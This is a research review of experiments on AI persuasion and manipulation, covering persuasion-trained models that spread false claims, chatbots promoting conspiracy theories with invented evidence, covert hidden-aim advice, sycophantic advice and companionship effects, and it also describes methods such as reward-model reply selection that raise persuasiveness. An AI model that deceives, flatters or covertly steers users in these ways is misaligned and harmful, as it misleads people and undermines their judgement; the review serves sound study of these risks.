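*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a newer experiment that found a clearer effect under stronger pressure. It used reinforcement learning to train models purely to shift a simulated listener's beliefs. False information, misrepresentation and coercion all increased substantially, with larger increases when the listener was harder to persuade. This fits earlier findings that training for human reactions can make a model less honest. The finding about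 a susceptible 2 per cent still comes only from the 2024 experiment, whose model was far weaker than today's.

### Real users and simulated ones

Training on ratings from real people also makes models more sycophantic, but the effect is much milder than in the therapy conversations. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbots. Two years later, 530 of those people came back and talked to the original and trained models without knowing which was which. They rated the trained models about 4 to 6 points higher out of 100. On ten-point scales, the trained models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend rather than a tool.

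After adjusting for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. An extra point for specific, tailored content was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, so people rewarded substance more than flattery. Kirk and colleagues trained their model once on existing ratings. Repeated rounds of training on new ratings, as Williams and colleagues used, might have shifted the model further.

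Some of what such scales measure may also be harmless. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, point out that validation and a positive tone are also signs that someone listens well to people they disagree with. A test that counts warmth as sycophancy would therefore penalise a chatbot for correcting someone kindly. Among replies with equivalent content, people preferred the more receptive ones and expected users to be more willing to listen to them.

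Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o imitate each participant. The imitations ranked the four kinds of model in much the same order as people did overall, but they predicted individuals' choices poorly. They picked the participant's favourite 40 per cent of the time when given that person's actual conversations and 32 per cent when they held their own, against 25 per cent by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. The imitations were also more alike than real people and had a weaker preference for relationship-seeking. Simulated users may therefore be a reasonable guide to what people like overall, as El and Zou's product descriptions suggest. They are a poorer guide to whether a model could identify vulnerable people, because that depends on how individuals differ.

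Training assistants on the approval of simulated users is also becoming practical. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on records of real conversations to produce private reactions and a rating after each reply. Training an assistant on those ratings worked as well as using a separate model as judge, and took less than half the computing power. If developers adopt this method, a flaw in the simulated users could teach an assistant bad habits before any real person has talked to it.

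## Experiments in which chatbots try to change minds

Simulated users can show what training rewards, but testing whether a chatbot can change people's minds requires human participants. In recent years, researchers have run large experiments in which they tell a model which way to move someone's opinion and measure how far it moves. In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a typed conversation with the model, and rate the statement again. A control group talks to a model about something unrelated, such as recycling. The effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' second ratings.

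### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three studies in which a total of 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. Conversation was more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model, by 41 per cent with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with GPT-4.5.

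The researchers then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining | 1.6 | Higher in larger models, if developers tuned them all alike |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | Down 12.5 percentage points |
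| A reward model choosing each reply (open models) | 2.3 | Down 2.2 percentage points |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | Down from 78 to 62 per cent in the newer GPT-4o |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 | – |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were the same size was greater than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trained each version, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training caused the difference.

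The reward model worked much like the ones developers use in RLHF, except that it predicted changes of opinion instead of approval. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. It was then as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a group with a modest budget could build a chatbot about as persuasive as a commercial model but without its safeguards. The method added much less to the persuasiveness of models that their developers had already trained heavily.

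Of eight prompts, the one that asked for facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that campaigners favour did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

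The combination of model, training and prompt that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average condition produced roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation.

Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. The researchers gave the model a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained models on people's age, politics and other details, but no method added as much as one point. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports similar results from another experiment, in which customised messages worked no better than one basic argument. Conversation had no advantage in that experiment either, which conflicts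 with the 2025 finding, though the 2025 sample was exceptionally large. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and others in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. They suggest that results on personalisation conflict partly because studies define it differently.

Personalisation could still have a larger effect with better data. A short questionnaire gives a model far less information than years of viewing records or private conversations would. Any chatbot also adapts to what the person says, so even the "unpersonalised" conversations were personalised to some degree.

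*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could shift opinions about candidates, which might be harder to change than opinions about policies. The experiments took place during the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and in each a model argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while in Canada and Poland the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. Even the American effect was larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. The models again relied mostly on facts and evidence. Although they had instructions to stay truthful, those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Chiara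 Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), think that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge and so spread errors unevenly.

### Against debaters and canvassers

If a chatbot persuades by supplying facts quickly, even a well-prepared person should struggle to match it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Nobody told these people whether their partner was human.

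The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive than they were. It led professional canvassers by 5.9 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and ordinary online workers by 8.2. Of the people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

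The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, these debaters used 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance.

Restricting the AI to shorter, slower replies made much more difference. Normally it wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

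This supports the idea that the volume of information gives AI its advantage, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because shorter, slower replies also give people more time to think of objections. Other evidence fits the claims explanation better. When the AI was slowed, the ratings that fell most were participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

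The format also favored the chatbot, because the conversations took place in typed text between strangers, and the humans couldn't paste in prepared material or start typing before their partner had replied. A canvasser on a doorstep or a trusted friend might be more persuasive.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as attitudes, because people can change their minds about a cause without ever acting on it. Models talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The models were instructed to get each person to sign without revealing this aim. To sign, people had to give their real name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

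In the first of two studies, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, it raised the share by 19.7 points, while support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The second study also compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies increased it by 23.7 points.

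The models changed opinions mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, and changed behaviour mostly among people who did. Much of the effect on signing therefore came from getting sympathisers to act. A chatbot that is good at changing minds may not be the best at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects across the versions they tested, but they compared only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link.

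Giving up money is a little harder than signing a petition that appears in a window inside a survey. In the last of the studies comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The finding that AI was more than three times as effective comes from this comparison, which doesn't show how people would respond to a request for a monthly donation.

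### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A model can argue for voting reform without misleading anyone, because reasonable people disagree about it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories, where arguing in favor is more likely to mislead, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told a model to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

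| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change when told to debunk it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

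These figures compare people's beliefs before and after the conversation. There was no control group, but earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked about something else. GPT-4o was about as good at spreading doubtful beliefs as at correcting them, and its ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. People also rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour after talking to standard GPT-4o, which had invented evidence.

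The "truth constraint" in the paper's title is the instruction to use only accurate claims. It cut the harmful effect by about two thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. In 15 per cent of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64 per cent of standard GPT-4o's.

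An instruction in the prompt can't stop someone who writes the prompt and wants to mislead people, but a developer can build the constraint into the model. GPT-5.2, which Costello and colleagues also tested, mostly argued against the theories it had been told to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The prompt allowed it to invent evidence, so this behavior must have come from OpenAI's training or safeguards. The models from the other three companies generally promoted the theories as instructed.

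In a second conversation, a model told participants that the first conversation had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. The participant with the theory about aircraft trails, who had talked to standard GPT-4o, ended at 10 per cent. But this correction came minutes after the deception and dealt with every false claim, which would rarely happen outside an experiment.

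People were also more careful about what they would say in public. After a debunking conversation, the share willing to post in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a conversation promoting it, no model raised that share by more than 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The researchers used mock posts to avoid putting more conspiracy theories online.

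### Advice with a hidden aim

Participants in these political experiments at least knew what the conversation was about, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether to start investing has less reason to suspect a sales pitch. Akbulut and colleagues evaluated Gemini 3 Pro for Google DeepMind by giving the model a covert goal and having it talk to people about public policy, finance or health. Their nine studies covered these subjects in Britain, the United States and India, with 10,101 participants in total.

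In one version, the prompt included instructions to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, it contained only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent information. Comparing the two helps separate a model's own tendency to manipulate from its willingness to follow instructions. The model did behave manipulatively when instructed to.

The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what the model added to one-sided information. This is a stricter test than comparing the model with no information. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, which the researchers measured partly by asking people to commit money. The results varied by subject and country, so a test on British voters may not reliably predict how a model would influence Indian investors.

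The frequency of manipulative cues didn't consistently predict how much people changed. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In this study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or privacy. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it, and others had a benign one. The manipulation that four existing methods detected in the conversations didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it.

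A chatbot with no obvious tricks can still steer people by choosing which options to mention, so training a model to avoid flattery and guilt trips may reduce the harm in the process but do little about the harm in the outcome.

Another defence is to warn people during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that labels manipulative replies, explains how each tactic works and names the hidden aim it may serve. They had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim, with or without these warnings. People who saw the warnings shifted their beliefs 78 per cent less towards the model's aim, and rated the advice as more biased and the model as less reliable.

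That is a large reduction, but both groups talked to a manipulative model, so the comparison can't show whether the same warnings would also put people off good advice from an honest one. Any real detector would sometimes flag such advice by mistake. The warnings also both point out particular tactics and reveal that the model has an agenda. Since the tactics alone seem to predict little about how much people are swayed, learning about the agenda may account for most of the benefit. If so, a plain notice of who is paying for the advice might achieve much of it. A company that profits from a hidden aim is unlikely to add either kind of warning voluntarily, so someone else, such as the browser maker, might have to provide it.

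### When a stream of facts becomes manipulation

Some of the evidence that models use to persuade people is false, and listeners can't tell which, so a model that argues with evidence may only seem to be persuading rationally. In the comparison with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

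Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on the definition. A false claim misrepresents information, so El-Sayed and colleagues' definition covers it if it is also likely to make the person's decision worse. Noggle's trickery account applies less clearly, because a model told only to persuade may not be trying to create false beliefs. Klenk's account fits best, because the model is prompted to say whatever will move the listener, whether or not it gives her a real reason to change her mind.

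An experiment within the 2025 studies supports this reading. Researchers told one large model to use made-up information, and it made more false claims than under the ordinary prompt for facts but wasn't any more persuasive. The results for conspiracy theories are similar. The share of false claims was more than twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for Claude Opus 4.6, yet Gemini moved belief less. The falsehoods seem to be mainly a by-product of producing so many claims. If so, a campaign with a sound case could insist on accuracy and lose little persuasiveness, and one that doesn't insist on it is careless in the way Klenk describes. Only someone arguing for a false conclusion would lose much persuasiveness, because there is less true evidence to use.

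True claims can mislead too. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in it by about 5 to 12 points, depending on the study. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. The man who told his friend about plane crashes did the same thing, and a fact-checker checking each statement separately would find nothing wrong.

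The number of claims might also be a problem. Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to check. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion. The third is a mental shortcut, and a system that relied on it would be exploiting a weakness even if every claim were true. Researchers could test this by adding weak but true claims to a strong case. If the added claims made the case more persuasive, the shortcut would be the more likely explanation.

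### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measure opinions within minutes of the conversation, and the effects shrink considerably afterwards. In the 2025 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

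The comparison with human experts had the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people rated the same issues again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra generosity towards Save the Children had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people another £1.

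A lasting effect of two points from one short conversation is still notable, and makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the effect is much too small to support the more alarming interpretations of the first results. The result also doesn't cover people who talk to the same chatbot every day, which is the case that matters most in practice. Repeated conversations might renew the effect or add to it, or people might get used to the chatbot's arguments and discount them.

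### What paid participants cannot show

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention. Outside a study, a chatbot with a political message has no effect on people who don't want to discuss politics with it or who close the window, even if the conversation would move the opinions of those who finished it by 10 points.

Payment alone doesn't explain why people kept talking to the chatbots in the 2025 studies, since they could leave after two exchanges and receive the same fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. Being in an experiment may also make people harder to persuade. The voters in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, while a person using a covertly biased assistant wouldn't have that warning. These experiments could therefore overstate or understate the effect of ordinary use, and only a test in ordinary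 use can settle which. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports one such field experiment.

Averages from online panels are also a poor guide to the effects on the people most at risk. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while political views, age and religion made no reliable difference. They estimated that the gap between promoting a theory and debunking it was 39 points in the most easily persuaded quarter of participants and 17.5 points in the least easily persuaded quarter. No ethics board would let researchers test how far a chatbot could push someone in a crisis towards a decision that would seriously hurt them.

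## Experiments in which influence is a side effect

Experiments in which an AI is told to persuade people show what a propagandist could achieve. They are less informative about unintended manipulation, in which a company wants good ratings or frequent use and its product changes users' beliefs or preferences as a side effect. To study this kind of manipulation, researchers give people a tool for some other purpose, such as writing a post or getting advice, and vary one feature that a developer might plausibly ship. The users don't expect an argument and aren't asked to consider one.

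### Displayed ratings and the viewer's own taste

The oldest evidence of this kind concerns tastes. Many recommender systems show a prediction of how much the user will like something, such as four stars out of five. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) describes three laboratory experiments on whether such predictions affect how people rate things when they consume them. In two of them, people rated television programmes, and their ratings moved towards the prediction they had seen.

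Psychologists call this anchoring, in which a number that someone sees before making a judgement shifts the judgement towards it. In the 2013 experiments, the effect was linear over the range the researchers tested. If inflating a prediction by half a star raised a viewer's own rating from 3 to 3.2, inflating it by a full star would raise it to about 3.4. The researchers found no sign of a threshold below which an error in the prediction had no effect.

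A higher rating could mean that the viewer enjoyed the programme more, or that she enjoyed it just as much but used the displayed number to turn a vague feeling into stars. Only the first is a change in taste, and a rating alone can't distinguish them. The distinction hardly matters for the recommender, because it learns from the ratings. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* points out that anchored ratings contaminate the system's data and make its later recommendations worse. A system that overestimates how much someone likes crime dramas will receive ratings that seem to confirm the estimate. If its makers score it on how well it predicts ratings, it will also look more accurate than it is.

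Similar effects occur in judgements that have a right answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could revise their own. They changed about 33 per cent of their answers when the algorithm's answer differed and 0.3 per cent when it matched. Working with the algorithm also made their judgements more biased.

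### Autocomplete with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side as they typed. The writers then answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts.

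*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) found that people who wrote with an AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say in a survey that they held the assistant's opinion. Convenience could explain the difference in the paragraphs, since accepting a suggested sentence is easier than composing one, but it doesn't as easily explain the survey answers.

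The language models of 2023 were crude by present standards, and many people have no firm view on social media. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports two larger experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. Participants' writing and their later survey answers again moved towards the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift in attitudes at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

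Attitudes shifted even among people who didn't accept the suggested text, so the effect can't be explained entirely by people coming to believe what they have written. Reading the suggestions was apparently enough, perhaps because they brought one side's reasons to mind while the writer was looking for something to say. If so, part of the effect might be ordinary persuasion by reasons. But it looks more like manipulation because most participants found the suggestions reasonable and noticed neither the slant nor the change in their own views. Mor Naaman, an information scientist who worked on both sets of experiments, calls it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

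Warning participants about the possible bias, whether before or after they wrote, didn't meaningfully reduce the shift. Smith and colleagues tested warnings that labelled particular replies and named the hidden aim, and these worked much better. A general warning leaves users to find the bias themselves, which most people in these experiments couldn't do.

The researchers chose the slant and made it consistent. A commercial assistant's slant on the death penalty is probably weaker and more erratic, so the half-point effect measures what a biased assistant could do and is only weak evidence of what current ones are doing. A slant that a model picked up by accident from its training text should have the same effect as an equally strong deliberate one, and it would push everyone who used that model in the same direction.

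### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy can occur without any political slant, and training on human approval can strengthen it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy is when people ask for personal advice. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

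The researchers then tested how such advice affects people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. A sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, while another version disapproved. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated how right they had been at about 5.2 out of 7, compared with about 4.2 in the other group. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, at about 4.4 compared with 4.9.

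In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for repair, as one would expect since people have less invested in an imaginary quarrel. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply and 50 per cent after a sycophantic one. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, although no one received the letters.

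People also liked the advice that had this effect. They rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but didn't weaken its effect on their judgement. Making the tone warm or mechanical didn't change that effect either.

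The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared the flattering chatbot only with a disapproving one, so the one-point gap could come from flattery raising people's confidence or from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so some participants may have been right to think they had nothing to apologise for.

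Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, using a second model to strip validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict were no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at seeing that person's point of view, than those who had a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the newer result suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from their disapproving chatbot. On that reading, the main harm of sycophancy is that the user misses a useful objection.

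Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while another group used no AI in the study. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people who used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

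Both differences are about 0.2 SD, and satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic version spent as much time with others as the neutral group did and felt as well understood by them. They were also no less humble about their own opinions and no more inclined to think themselves better than average. The researchers' analysis suggests that the chatbot lowered satisfaction because it seemed to understand people almost as well as their friends and family did.

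Giving users a choice may not prevent this. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say their favourite gave the most useful advice.

### Attachment over several weeks

If people return to a chatbot because it makes them feel understood, they may also come to depend on it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

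In the most worrying result, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But people chose how long to talk, so those whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which doesn't rule this out.

The features that the researchers did assign had tiny effects. After adjustment for time spent, the voice groups scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than the text group on a four-point loneliness scale, and 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. People talked for longer when the chatbot had a voice, however, and adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can distort the comparison. Personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 points and lowered dependence by 0.06, compared with a free choice of topic. Across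 all groups, people became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable over the month, but no group went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's friendliness more precisely. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing a personal interest. Adding it made the model friendlier, and subtracting it made the model more distant. Users couldn't talk the model out of a manner set this way as easily as one set by a prompt.

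The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths. Each weekday for four weeks, participants talked for five to ten minutes about either their emotional lives or government policy. The table compares the friendlier versions with the more distant ones, in points out of 100 unless marked otherwise.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
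| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) |

Over the month, how much people enjoyed the AI diverged from how much they wanted it. In the first session, the friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, their lead had shrunk to 4 points. Participants' sadness when the week's conversations ended grew in all groups, and faster with the friendlier versions, though most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a friendly version instead of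 a distant one.

The increase in people's intention to seek AI companionship comes closest in these studies to a measured preference shift. As in the two-step example of the gardening and feud videos, exposure raised later demand, but here it took repeated use. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had just one conversation, and a month later the model's friendliness had made no detectable difference to this intention. A company that trained a chatbot to increase return visits could therefore end up rewarding friendliness partly because it changes what users want. Ratings from single conversations, which developers commonly use, would create a different problem by overstating how much people will enjoy a friendly model after a month.

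Attachment and demand peaked at a moderate friendliness setting of +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, and people found the friendliest version off-putting. When the researchers scored 100 commercial and open models, the median 2025 model scored about +0.28, already not far from the setting with the largest effect.

People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. Comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that this gap arose because the policy group improved while the emotional group stayed the same. This explanation is tentative because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

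### What memory adds

Half of the participants in the four-week trial used a model with memory of earlier conversations. Memory made people see the AI as slightly more like a friend, but it had no detectable effect on how much they liked it or on their emotional and social health. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), tested personalisation directly. For five days, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had memory of the previous days, a second had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about them.

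Participants noticed the personalisation, but it had little effect. On the main outcomes, neither personalised version made people feel closer to the chatbot, report more intimate conversations, or regret what they had shared. In a test of over-reliance, participants had to give plausible uses for a household object. Personalisation did not make them accept more of the AI's impossible suggestions. Those using the version with memory did accept somewhat more of its plausible ones, though this was one of many exploratory comparisons. Both personalised versions initially made people less willing to take advice. The version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its effect probably came from the researchers' instructions on how to behave.

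In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot from day to day and rated it as more competent and useful. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure matters more than personalisation. That is plausible, but every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of exposure to the AI from that of growing used to the study. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Comfort with asking people had fallen in both the memory group and the group with no personalisation. It held up better in the questionnaire group, perhaps because a chatbot that recites a user's profile feels less like a confidant.

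These null results come from tests that used a few pages of notes about each person. Akbulut and colleagues say a model might affect people differently if it had access to their email or browsing history, or if it drew its own inferences about them. They had instructed their model not to speculate. They also warn that personalisation could make sycophancy worse, because a chatbot with information about a user's opinions can tailor its answers to endorse them.

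### From a side effect to an incentive

The training experiments used simulated users, so they couldn't show how real people react to flattery. In the experiments with real people, participants gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise, and many chose the flattering chatbot when they could compare. The behaviour that earns approval thus also changes people. This fits Klenk's account of manipulation better than accounts that require an intention to trick, because a developer who selects for approval need not care whether the user has good reason to feel vindicated.

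But earning approval and changing the user are separate effects. A flattering reply may get a high rating because it is pleasant, and the user's growing conviction may add nothing to the reward. The growing wish for AI companionship could create an incentive to influence users if it led them to use the product more, but Kirk and colleagues didn't measure later use. No experiment described here trained a chatbot on people's reactions and then followed the same people to see whether the changes in them had raised the chatbot's score.

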